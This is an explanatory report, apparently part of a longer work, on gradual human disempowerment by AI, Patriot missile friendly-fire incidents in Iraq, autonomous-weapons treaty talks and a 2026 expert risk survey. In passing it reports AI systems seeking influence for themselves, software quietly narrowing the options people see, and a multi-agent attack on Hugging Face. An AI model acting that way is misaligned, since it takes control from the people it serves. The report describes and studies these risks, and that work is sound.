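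80,000 Hours describes how this might look inside an institution. At first, companies and politicians adopt AI because it helps them, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI system, and the share price collapses because the system had the better strategy. Officials want to change a public service but no longer understand the software that runs it. Throughout, the systems optimize for measures of success, such as profit or viewing time, that only partly match what is good for people.

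The board and the officials still have the legal right to say no, but they depend on the systems too much to use it. A society that ran its hospitals, food deliveries and tax offices on AI would be in the same position on a larger scale. It could vote to switch the systems off, but it would first have to train people to do the work, and the people who could teach them might have retired. The loss of individual skills, which the colonoscopy studies tried to measure, would then limit what a parliament can decide.

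*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on a system without being disempowered. Modern cities depend on electricity, but their residents can still change the rules for power companies or vote for politicians who will. The danger grows when people also lose the means to change the system they depend on.

### Half of all wages: a tax example

Taxes are the easiest part of the argument to put into numbers. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, taxes averaged 33.7% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). That total included social security contributions (8.8% of GDP), personal income tax (8.2%) and payroll taxes (0.5%).

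Personal income tax also falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. In a separate chapter, the OECD (2025) found that income tax raised 8.6% of GDP in 29 member countries, and that about 70% of this (6.0% of GDP) came from employees' earnings. If the same proportion holds for all 38 countries, income tax on wages comes to 5.7% of GDP. Adding contributions and payroll taxes gives 15.0% of GDP, so about 45% of all tax revenue depends on wages. The true figure is probably slightly lower, since self-employed people pay some of the contributions.

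Now suppose that AI moves half of all wage income to the owners of capital, meaning the people and companies that own the machines and software. Assume that:

- wages, including employers' contributions, make up half of GDP;
- GDP, the tax rate on the remaining wages and all other taxes stay the same;
- the moved income stays in the country, which taxes it at a single rate.

Governments collect 15.0% of GDP from wages worth 50% of GDP, an average rate of 30%. As a rough check, the Financial Times' *Taxes on wages hit decade high across OECD countries* puts the tax on a single worker with an average wage at 35.1% of employment costs in 2025, and many people with children or low pay owe less. If half of the wages move, the state loses 7.5% of GDP in tax but recovers some of this by taxing the moved income, which is worth 25% of GDP.

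| Tax rate on the moved income | Total revenue, % of GDP | Change in revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 33.7 | – | 45% |
| 30% | 33.7 | none | 22% |
| 21.2% | 31.5 | −7% | 24% |
| 10% | 28.7 | −15% | 26% |

The average official corporate tax rate in a large group of countries is 21.2%, according to the tax news site Regfollower, which cites the OECD. Governments collect less than this because companies can deduct many costs and shift profits abroad. Taxes on companies and on individuals' capital income raise about 4.3% of GDP. If profits, interest and rent make up 40% of GDP, the effective rate is about 11%, so the bottom row may be the most realistic under present laws.

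A 15% fall in revenue would be severe, especially as the state would have to support many people without work. The state could avoid this fall by taxing capital as heavily as it now taxes wages. But only 22% of its revenue would then depend on people having jobs, so it would have less financial reason to educate them, keep them healthy or avoid a general strike.

Nothing like this shift has happened yet. The OECD (2025) reports that tax revenue reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and that taxes on labour drove the increase. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from wages fell in 19 of the 29 countries, but income tax on wages grew as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29.

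### Winner and Christiano

The worry that people might lose control of technology without any machine rebelling is much older than current AI. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined it as a theme in political thought. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school does this when it starts to value whatever a standardised test can measure. Winner thought technology could be out of control even though people had built every part of it and ran it every day. Surber's use of "autonomy" to mean control that people have given away resembles this view.

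Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar idea to machine learning in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning is good at improving whatever its users can measure, but that many important things are hard to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives. As the systems grow stronger, the gap between the measure and the real goal widens, and people find it harder to notice or correct. Christiano also described a more abrupt failure, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

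Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why institutions have served people until now. In Christiano's slow scenario, society pursues the wrong targets because the right ones are hard to measure. On their account, even a perfect measure of human welfare would not be enough, because a company that took time to consult it could lose to one that ignored it.

### Could loyal AI advisers protect people?

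One objection is that AI could solve the problem it creates. If everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and tell them how to keep it. A reader commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* makes a similar argument about "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down.

Kulveit replies that this delegates the problem to future AI without explaining how the AI would solve it. His co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a related point in an interview with Wilbin recorded in August 2025. He argues that competitive forces could still cause people to lose control even if AI faithfully follows its operators' goals.

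A loyal adviser would tell the owner of Hammer Co. to buy the robots, because otherwise her company would fail. Every other manufacturer's adviser would correctly say the same. The owners might all prefer that nobody automated so fast, but none of them can bring that about alone.

An AI assistant that is loyal to one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one person while a bystander shared the same small grid of squares, and counted how often the help left the bystander with less power to act. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out and achieve its user's goal, this happened in 96% of the generated layouts. It happened in 27% when the assistant tried to keep as many options as possible open for its user.

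A grid of squares is far simpler than an economy, and the large gap between the two rates suggests that designers can reduce the harm. More capable assistants also did not always do more harm. The objection is stronger than the replies suggest, because AI advisers could help people reach agreements. If all the hammer makers wanted slower automation, their AI systems could draft a common rule and check that everyone kept it. Competition is a coordination problem, and cheap expert negotiation might make coordination easier. It is an open question whether coordination would improve faster than AI intensifies the competition.

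### Votes, shares and legal rights

People would not lose their legal rights just because they lost their jobs. Shareholders would still own the automated companies and receive their profits, and voters could elect a government that taxed those profits and shared out the revenue. On this view, AI might let most people live comfortably without working, as many pensioners do.

Kulveit calls one version of this defence a shell game, after the trick in which a ball is always under another cup. When asked about the economy, people say the state will redistribute the wealth. When asked about the state, they say voters will control it, and when asked about voters, they rely on a healthy culture. Each answer assumes that people still control the other areas, which is the point in dispute.

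Legal power also needs people to enforce it. A court ruling against a president takes effect because officials and police officers carry it out and, in a crisis, because soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did this work, the outcome would depend on who could give the machines orders. People would still have a legal right to vote, but anyone who ignored the result would have less to fear.

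Still, the objection shows that it is unclear who would lose influence. Property rights have outlasted many technological changes, and the owners of AI companies would have the means and the motive to defend theirs. If they succeeded, most people would lose influence, but a small group would gain it. *The Silent Consensus* leaves open whether a few humans would rule, everyone would lose power, or the machines would treat people generously. Rule by a few would be a political disaster, but a different one from the disempowerment of all humanity, and ordinary measures such as competition law or wider share ownership might work better against it.

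### States that already live on oil

Some governments already get much of their income from oil, gas or minerals and depend less on taxing their citizens' wages. Political scientists call them rentier states, and they are the closest historical comparison to gradual disempowerment. Heavy reliance on corporate tax is a rough sign of a rentier state, since resource companies often pay much of that tax. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* (2025) uses OECD data to identify twelve countries that raise more than 40% of their tax revenue from corporate income tax. They include Norway, one of the world's most stable democracies, but also Equatorial Guinea and Chad, where rulers have held power for decades or passed it to their sons.

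These countries show that a government can stay accountable even when much of its revenue does not come from workers. Norway was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil in the North Sea, and its voters could decide how to use the money. A country that set up strong controls over AI wealth before that wealth arrived might do equally well. This suggests that the order of events matters, which is a reason to act early.

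But Norway is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because it still depends heavily on its workers. In 2023, personal income tax and social contributions provided 45% of its tax revenue, while corporate tax provided 28.8%, against an OECD average of 11.9%. Even a dictator with plenty of oil needs human soldiers, officials and engineers, who can desert him. Oil can replace people as a source of revenue, but people still have to command troops, write laws and produce television programmes. If AI could do all of this, rulers would depend on their people less than the rulers of any oil state have.

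### Why permanent loss is the hardest step to defend

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe because they think the loss of human influence could be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, such a catastrophe requires both that people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and that every realistic means of getting it back disappears for good. Evidence that people have little influence at one time has no bearing on whether they could regain it.

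History gives some reason to doubt this argument. Societies have ended serfdom, extended the vote and overthrown governments that looked secure. A gradual process also gives people time to notice it, and a few early failures could turn voters against further automation. Australia stopped Robodebt, though it took more than four years.

The supporters' best reply is that past recoveries may be a poor guide, because they often relied on people's usefulness, which AI would remove. Workers who won the vote could strike, for example, and armies that changed sides were made up of people. The different areas could also fail together, leaving no working institution from which to repair the others.

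This reply shows that recovery could become harder, but not that it would become impossible. For the loss to be permanent, automated institutions would have to remain stable for centuries through wars, technical failures and disputes among the AI systems, and nobody has shown that they would. A loss of influence that lasted two generations would still be terrible for those who lived through it, and the earlier steps of the argument are enough to make that a serious concern.

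Some critics dispute that disempowerment would be bad. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible society where people are happy being managed by benevolent AI, or one that knowingly chooses AI as its successor. The argument is mainly against reaching such a state by accident, through steps that few people would have endorsed had they known where those steps led.

### Attempts to measure the process

Researchers began trying to measure disempowerment in 2025 and 2026, mostly at the level of individuals. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, a figure also reported in *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*. It looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation leads a user to a distorted view of reality, to a value judgement that is not really her own, or to an action that conflicts with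 her values. Taking the chatbot's advice does not count by itself, for example when a user asks how to word a difficult message and recognises her own view in the answer.

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed signs of a severe case. Even if the rate were one in 2,000, ten million conversations a day would include 5,000 severe cases. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they could seldom know what users did afterwards or what they would have decided on their own.

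*Who's in Charge?* also describes how such cases could affect society. If people working with AI produce work that fits their values less well than what they would produce unaided, but produce it faster and more cheaply, competition would favour the distorted work. The study presents this as a possibility, and its data come from conversations, not from competing companies.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index of how much power a person loses to an AI adviser. Put simply:

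loss of power = what she could have achieved alone − what she can now expect to achieve

Both terms use the goals she had at the start. If she could have achieved 100 units alone and can expect 80 after a year with the adviser, the index is 20. An adviser that raised her prospects to 120 would give an index of −20. In the model, the adviser's influence can grow over time, and the more it grows, the less she could achieve by ignoring the advice. The model does not cover an adviser that changes her goals, which may be the more worrying case. In practice, researchers would have to estimate what she would have achieved without the adviser.

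Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND have modelled three ways that groups and institutions can lose control, which Boudreaux explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. A group may automate its members out of a decision, it may treat AI systems as members whose views count, or AI may control the agenda by choosing which options the members see. For example, a city council might vote freely on three flood-protection plans without knowing that software had discarded 37 others.

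Boudreaux suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision a system handles. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but a fall from 10% to 1% could mean either that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI agents, would help show which.

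No comparable index exists for whole societies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, and suggests that studies over time might eventually detect it before the worst effects occur. The paper is about military systems, but the gap also affects civilian research. The share of tax revenue that depends on wages could be one part of a wider index, but it would capture only the financial side of disempowerment and might fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population.

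### Proposed remedies

80,000 Hours summarises the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Governments could monitor how much influence people and AI have in each area, require human oversight of important decisions and tax the income from AI progressively. Societies could strengthen democratic procedures and encourage a culture that values human decisions. Developers could build systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete with other AI.

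Competition would also put pressure on many of these measures. A country that taxed AI heavily on its own might lose companies to its neighbours, just as Hammer Co. would lose customers. An international minimum rate would reduce this problem, but every large economy would have an incentive to stay out of it. Rules on human oversight would face the same problems as Robodebt and Article 14, because a person who signs off on decisions she cannot judge has no real influence over them.

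A higher tax on capital could replace the revenue in the example above and pay everyone an income, but the recipients would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Giving each citizen shares in AI companies, with voting rights, would address that dependence more directly. The shares would help only while courts enforced the owners' rights and the owners could understand what they were voting on.

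The most ambitious proposal is research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people, companies and AI systems working for human purposes. It does not yet offer a method that a government could adopt. 80,000 Hours is unsure which interventions would work best and mainly recommends more research.

In 1977 Winner had made a more practical proposal, that people agree to disconnect a technology for a limited time, with preparation, to find out what it does and how far they depend on it. For example, a tax office could process one week's returns each year without AI and record which tasks its staff could no longer do. The exercise would be expensive and would delay some refunds, but if the office could not manage the week, its minister would find out before an emergency or a dispute with the supplier made the problem urgent.

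## A military case: Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether to fire at what their computer had identified as an enemy missile. They fired and hit a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard. In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

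A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the US-led invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, which climb in a high arc and fall on their target. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. It had no assigned role against aircraft.

### How a battery mistook a Tornado for a missile

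The fullest public account of the first shooting is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. At about 18,000 feet it began to descend, and its flight then matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

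The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked it with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile.

Two forms of IFF might have prevented this. The battery's equipment for the encrypted form was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's equipment before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Those codes would have helped only if the fault had not affected that part of the Tornado's equipment.

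The missing IFF reply misled the crew twice. The computer counted it as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then used IFF to check the computer's conclusion. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm that conclusion, but the same fault had affected both results. An independent check would have needed another source, such as a headquarters that knew which aircraft were on their way home.

The battery had only a weak link to such a headquarters. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was largely cut off from its commanders, not that the machine chose its own actions. The board concluded that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

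A short delay might also have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. The board's figure of one minute covers only the time the crew had to decide.

The board found eight contributory factors, including the rules for firing, the crew's training and a return route that planners drew up without allowing for the position of the Patriot batteries. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

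### The F/A-18 and the F-16

Less is public about the F/A-18. The main official source is a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense. The full report is classified. According to the summary, the Patriot system misidentified the fighter as a ballistic missile. The summary does not explain how the error arose or how the crew came to fire. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

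Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with another Patriot battery, described similar errors in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). He recalled that operators' screens showed incoming ballistic missiles where there was sometimes nothing and sometimes an American aircraft. This is one journalist's recollection, but it fits what happened to the F/A-18.

In a third incident, two days after the loss of the Tornado, a US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he had attacked a Patriot battery.

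### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence, its main job, a substantial success. The board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The ballistic missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces.

Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure. The television programme 60 Minutes counted three friendly targets in 12 uses. It may have included the F-16, but that aircraft fired at the battery.

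The error rate is much lower when measured against all the aircraft that a Patriot might have mistaken for a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the batteries shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 missions. Friendly aircraft still made up a large share of the targets because Iraq fired so few missiles. Had it fired 900 and the batteries still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been 0.2%. The police program that scanned a million people for 100 offenders had the same problem.

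A crew may have good reason to fire even if most alarms are false. Suppose that a real missile would kill 20 people unless the crew shot it down, and that firing at a friendly jet would kill the two people aboard. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, holding fire results in an average of 20*p* deaths and firing results in 2(1 − *p*). Firing results in fewer deaths if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. But if only one alarm in 100 is real, firing results in about two deaths on average and holding fire results in 0.2.

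The Tornado's crew died partly because nobody had prepared the battery for a war in which *p* was low. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operation as largely automatic and notes that operators learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The British inquiry also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

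This differs somewhat from automation bias in the usual sense, in which people ignore clear evidence that the computer is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence apart from the computer's output, and they acted as they had been trained to.

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the operators' ability to keep track of everything in the air. The cause given was the focus of the training, so this is only indirect evidence that automation itself erodes skill.

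Some of the causes were ordinary, known faults. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share what they had detected. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures. That resembles Perrow's description of a normal accident, but a working IFF would probably have saved the Tornado.

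The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. A separate Army review, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, also examined how much expertise a crew needs to run such a system. More control alone would have achieved little in the Tornado's case, because the crew already controlled the decision to fire. They needed better information and a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

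### Which weapons count as autonomous?

Under a US Defense Department directive, a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. The Patriot that destroyed the Tornado was less autonomous, because its crew launched the missile. The case shows that a human decision may add little when the machine has supplied nearly all the information behind it.

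Some much older weapons do meet the definition. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen cites Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns developed in the 1970s to protect ships. Once a sailor switches them on, they search for, track and shoot at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within set limits. They use no AI and will destroy a friendly object that falls within those limits.

Newer weapons search a wider area. The Harpy, for example, circles over a region until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it. Schraagen cites a 2023 report of Ukraine using drones that identify and attack military objects by themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

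### Objections to autonomous weapons

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. The ICRC warns that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Schraagen is sceptical of the more alarming predictions but accepts that a weapon that searches a populated area for a general type of target increases the danger to bystanders.

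The Patriot shootings are only indirect evidence of this danger, since all three victims were military aircrew. But they show that software can misclassify a jet as a missile, although the two differ greatly in size and purpose. It is harder to tell a fighter without a uniform from a farmer, or to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender, because these judgements depend on what the person intends.

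Critics also fear that nobody may be answerable for a killing that no person decided on. Schraagen points out that people still activate these weapons and set their limits. An investigator could start with the commander who switched the weapon on, but that commander may bear little guilt if they could not have foreseen the result. Responsibility was already hard to assign in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew had followed their rules and other people had written the missile description, designed the training and planned the route.

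Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict faster than leaders can follow. Suppose two rival navies have defences that return fire within two seconds, and one system misidentifies a harmless drone as an attack and shoots. The other would respond, and the two could fire 300 shots between them in the ten minutes it takes to brief a head of government. The trading programs in the Flash Crash reacted to one another similarly, but the exchange could halt trading and cancel some of the trades. Enemies have no shared operator who can stop the shooting, and the deaths would be irreversible.

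Such an exchange is hypothetical. The F-16 incident shows one way it could start, since a radar operated by one part of the American forces provoked an attack by another. A human pilot chose to attack, so people can escalate by mistake too. But a pilot can also hold fire because something seems odd, and automatic return fire would remove that chance.

Another worry is that autonomous weapons could spread cheaply, because someone who has developed software that can find and attack a person can copy it to thousands of drones. A small group could then launch an attack that would otherwise need thousands of trained pilots. The campaign film *Slaughterbots* shows swarms of small drones using face recognition to kill many people. Schraagen objects that the film is fiction and that a successful demonstration proves little about performance in war, where conditions change and data are unreliable.

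He supports this with the slow progress of self-driving cars, though Waymo's driverless taxis have made that argument partly out of date. Still, his examples of what confuses such cars include broken traffic lights, which delayed Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. In war, an enemy would create such situations on purpose. Unreliability offers little protection against terrorists, who may not care whom their drones hit.

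A government might also go to war more readily if machines replaced its soldiers, since fewer families would lose someone and fewer voters might object. The same is true of cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, so autonomy would add to an existing problem. A leader would still have to expect retaliation, which could kill civilians at home.

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if they made no mistakes. They argue that a machine that kills a person because he matches a profile treats him as an object. This objection is one reason the ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

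### Arguments in their favour

The best argument for autonomy is that it speeds up defence. In a large attack, a ship's crew may have too little time to discuss each missile, and a gun such as Phalanx can respond before they have worked out what is happening. Patriot's record against the nine Iraqi missiles shows that a highly automated system can protect people. These systems mainly shoot at incoming objects, so their record is not evidence that a machine could safely choose human targets.

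Autonomous weapons can also keep soldiers out of danger. The foreword to Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, lists operating without a crew on board, swarms, and new ways for people and machines to work together among the military benefits. A drone that needs no radio link can continue its mission when an enemy jams radio signals.

Removing people from danger might prevent some mistaken shootings. The Patriot crew fired because they believed a missile was coming at them. If the battery had been unmanned and no nearby troops had needed its protection, its commanders could have risked the equipment and waited to see whether the track changed course. But they would have had to program the battery to wait.

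### The talks in Geneva and New York

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, in talks that Surber criticised for leaving out peacetime. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

Progress was slow. The ICRC called the 2021 review conference a missed opportunity. In 2023 a group of government experts concluded that states should limit the targets of autonomous weapons and the duration and scope of their operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports. The parties then gave the group ten days of meetings a year until 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president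 had wanted a treaty finished by 2026.

The UN General Assembly offered a way around the consensus rule. One of its resolutions opened informal talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, noted that states outside the CCW could join these talks and that no single state could block them. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states.

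The experts in Geneva also made progress, and by 2025, 39 parties considered the draft text good enough to start negotiating, according to the ICRC (2025). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapon systems on 5 September 2026. This was a first step towards possible treaty talks, but the definition was not legally binding.

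The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings also had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

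The parties finally agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's president told AFP that some states had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). A group of experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, which is fair because the same states that blocked a binding treaty in November can block one in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, where no opponent would have a veto, but the countries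 with the most advanced weapons might then refuse to join.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A system like Patriot, which is meant to shoot at missiles, would probably be restricted. A rule that only required a person to approve each shot would not have saved the Tornado. Limits on targets might have saved it if they had required the army to base its description of an anti-radiation missile on the missiles Iraq was known to have, rather than on those found worldwide.

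## How the cases compare with one another and with military use

The Patriot crews had an enemy and a powerful weapon, but nobody meant to kill the three airmen who died. Most of the harm in the civilian cases was also unintended. The table compares all eight cases. Surber's 2018 paper described threats rather than an event, so the table represents it with mass disinformation, the first threat she discussed.

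| Case | Intent to harm, adversary | Speed | People exposed | Visibility | Reversibility | Who answers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Yes, often a hidden one | Hours to years | Whole electorates | Low | A court can annul a vote but not change minds | Often nobody traceable | Election and media law |
| Colonoscopy software | None | Months | Patients at four centres | Only in statistics | Skill perhaps, a missed cancer often not | Doctor and hospital | Medical law |
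| Robodebt | None | Over four years | About 433,000 | Demands visible, illegality hidden | Money yes, deaths no | The Australian state, few officials | Welfare and administrative law |
| Flash Crash | None, apart from one spoofer | 36 minutes | Investors across the US | Obvious | Mostly | Disputed | Securities and futures law |
| San Francisco taxis | None | Hours | One city | Obvious | Mostly, but not an ambulance's delay | Waymo | State permit rules |
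| Hugging Face | None | Days | One company and its users | Hidden until the company found it | Mostly, but not the loss of private data | OpenAI | Computer-crime law, untested |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Probably decades | Everyone | Low | Disputed | Nobody in particular | None that covers the whole |
| Patriot | Iraq was the enemy, but the victims were friendly | About a minute | Coalition aircrew | Obvious | No | Many people in the military | Laws of war, military rules |

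These cases are not a random sample, so the table cannot show how often each kind of harm occurs, but it suggests that fast failures are easier to see. After the Patriot shootings, the Flash Crash and the San Francisco stoppage, it was obvious that something had gone wrong. Robodebt ran for years before the government admitted it was unlawful, and a loss of medical skill may appear only when someone compares the records. The Hugging Face attack is an exception, since the agents worked quickly but OpenAI took eight days to notice.

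### Shared causes and separate ones

Some causes appear in both civilian and military cases. One is a check that relies on the same information as the error it should catch. Both the Patriot crew's identification check and Robodebt's request that people confirm their annual income had this flaw, so they made a false result look better supported.

Organisations also kept procedures that had suited earlier conditions, such as the Patriot crews' training for heavy missile attacks and Waymo's remote check at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

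In several cases someone had noticed the problem beforehand, and better software would not have made anyone act on the warning. The encrypted identification signal had performed badly in exercises, government lawyers had doubted income averaging in 2014, and an OpenAI team had seen its agents' messages in May.

*AI for peace* (Giovanardi, 2024) reports that the UN's disarmament research institute sorts the dangers of AI for international security into miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Miscalculation means acting on a flawed picture of events, which a welfare office can do as easily as an army. The Flash Crash resembled escalation because each program's reaction prompted the next. Proliferation, the spread of new weapons, is more specific to military use, although a powerful AI model, like a weapon that has spread, cannot be taken back once a company releases it openly.

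Only armed forces routinely face an enemy with a reason to cause mistakes. An opposing army would study Patriot's software for weaknesses, whereas a power cut that affects Waymo's software is not designed to exploit it. A weapon's error can also kill directly. A Patriot battery killed two people after one wrong identification, while a driverless taxi can wait too long at many junctions without hurting anyone.

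Saving money was a motive mainly in the civilian cases, above all in Robodebt. A clinic may also save time by not having staff practice working without its software. Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to investigate both the military loss of the F/A-18 and the civilian stoppage in San Francisco.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Comparing cases cannot show which risks are larger. Saeri and colleagues tried to estimate this in a study published in June 2026, using the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so they can learn from the others without deferring to the most famous. The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

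For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe. Examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than US$100 billion and a global collapse of democracy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

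Under business as usual, the average estimate for a catastrophe was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) from weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) from power centralisation. These intervals overlap so much that the study gives little reason to rank one risk above the other.

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate was 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The estimates for overreliance, loss of human agency and multi-agent risk must therefore be between 5% and 10%.

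Overreliance ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more striking, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes a panel member who feared that nobody would know what was going on if 100 or 200 linked agents operated across several continents. The panel finished its work eight months before about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so its estimates of multi-agent risk do not reflect that attack.

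### How far to trust the estimates

The percentages summarise opinions and do not measure how often anything happens. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, but these are hard to compare because one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Different experts rated different risks, so a difference between the percentages for two risks may partly reflect who answered.

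The scale also equates different kinds of harm. If a million deaths and a loss of US$100 billion are both the threshold for catastrophe, each death is equated with a loss of US$100,000, far less than the value that safety regulators in rich countries usually place on a life. A risk that mainly causes financial loss can therefore reach the top level more easily than one that mainly causes deaths.

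The lower levels have the same problem. A financial loss between US$100 million and US$10 billion counts as "severe", while one to 99 casualties count only as "substantial". By these measures, the money Robodebt took would rank above the Patriot shootings. Someone who cares most about deaths might reverse that order, especially if Robodebt had caused only financial harm.

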